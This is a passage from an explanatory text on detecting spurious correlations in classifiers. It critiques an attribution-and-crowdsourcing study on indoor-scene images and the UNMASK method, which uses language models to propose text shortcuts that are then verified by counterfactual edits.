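Suppose the data also includes 20 arthritic knees without a tag, and the model misses 16 of them. The error rate for this group is 80%, but the feature they share is a missing tag, which is hard to notice. Healthy knees with a tag would be more revealing, because the tag would be visible in the images the model got wrong. An engineer who wants to start from errors should therefore use data from another hospital, where the correlation probably doesn't hold.

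*Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (Chai, Qi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combines saliency maps with human descriptions. For a classifier of 12 kinds of indoor scene, the researchers drew images at random from the validation data, without first selecting those with a high loss. Crowd workers looked at saliency maps for 240 images and wrote down which concept had confused the model and which one it should have used. In one case, the model mistook an art studio for a museum, and the workers named a leather bag as the confusing concept and a camera as the valid one.

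A text-to-image model then produced new pictures of art studios with cameras, and the researchers added the most useful ones to the training data. Retraining with 1,500 new images in total raised accuracy from 86.75% to 89.92%. The improvement doesn't show that the bag caused the mistake. Testing that would require removing the bag and running the model again. The new images could also teach the model another spurious correlation, that a camera means an art studio.

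Chai and colleagues also tried replacing the workers with GPT-4, which listed ten typical concepts for each scene. Accuracy was only 87.42%, and they conclude that people are still needed. But without the step that selects the most useful images, accuracy with the workers' concepts was at most 87.57%, so much of the workers' advantage may come from the selection. GPT-4 was also asked to list what defines a scene, not what had confused this classifier.

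### Can a language model name the candidates?

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to propose signals in text, with a program to check each proposal:

1. Show a language model batches of training examples without their labels, and ask for surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text.
2. Merge duplicates and keep the patterns that are associated with a label, first in one part of the data and then again in another.
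3. Check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. Have a language model edit the pattern out of each text without changing the meaning, and have a second one check the edit. Measure the fall in the probability of the associated label.

Step 2 uses the odds ratio. Suppose 60 of 100 texts with the word "never" have the label "contradiction", and 300 of 1,000 texts without the word do. The odds are 60/40 and 300/700, so the odds ratio is 3.5. The odds ratio describes only the data, and a model trained on the data may or may not use the word.

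Step 4 attributes the probability of a label to named patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as confirmed if removing it lowered that probability by more than about 3 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. They tried this on three tasks. In the first, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Classifier | Patterns tested | Confirmed |
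|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Relation between two sentences | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxic online comments | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Toxic online comments | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 13 | 0 |

The survival rate therefore ranged from 0% to 100%. These counts include only patterns that had passed the statistical filter, so the share of original proposals that survived must be lower. When the researchers applied the first two steps to data on which chatbot answers people prefer, none of the 95 candidates in one category passed the filter.

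The film reviews show why the last step is needed. The patterns were mostly sentiment words, which naturally go with the label, and replacing them while keeping the sentiment hardly affected the model. In the sentence task, the pattern with an odds ratio of 10 failed the test for both classifiers. For the toxic comments, the edits often removed several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each. Under a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT relied on nine of the ten.

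Listing individual words would have missed some important signals. In the toxic comments, the ten words with the strongest statistical link to the label were all insults. The language model's patterns also included references to six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's creators had marked, although the model had no access to those marks.

This search needs almost no human labour beyond an audit, in which 94 of 100 edited texts kept their correct label. But it can find only patterns that fit in a short expression, which excludes most differences in topic or style. It is also unclear how well it would find a new shortcut, because researchers had already published the main ones in the sentence task, and the language model's training data may have included them.

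For images, Ravuru and Srivastava mention SpurLens, a 2025 method that compares a model's accuracy on pictures with and without a cue. Like the otter comparison, this measures a correlation, so a proposed cue would still have to pass the direct test. Editing a cue out of a photograph without changing anything else is usually harder than rewording a sentence.
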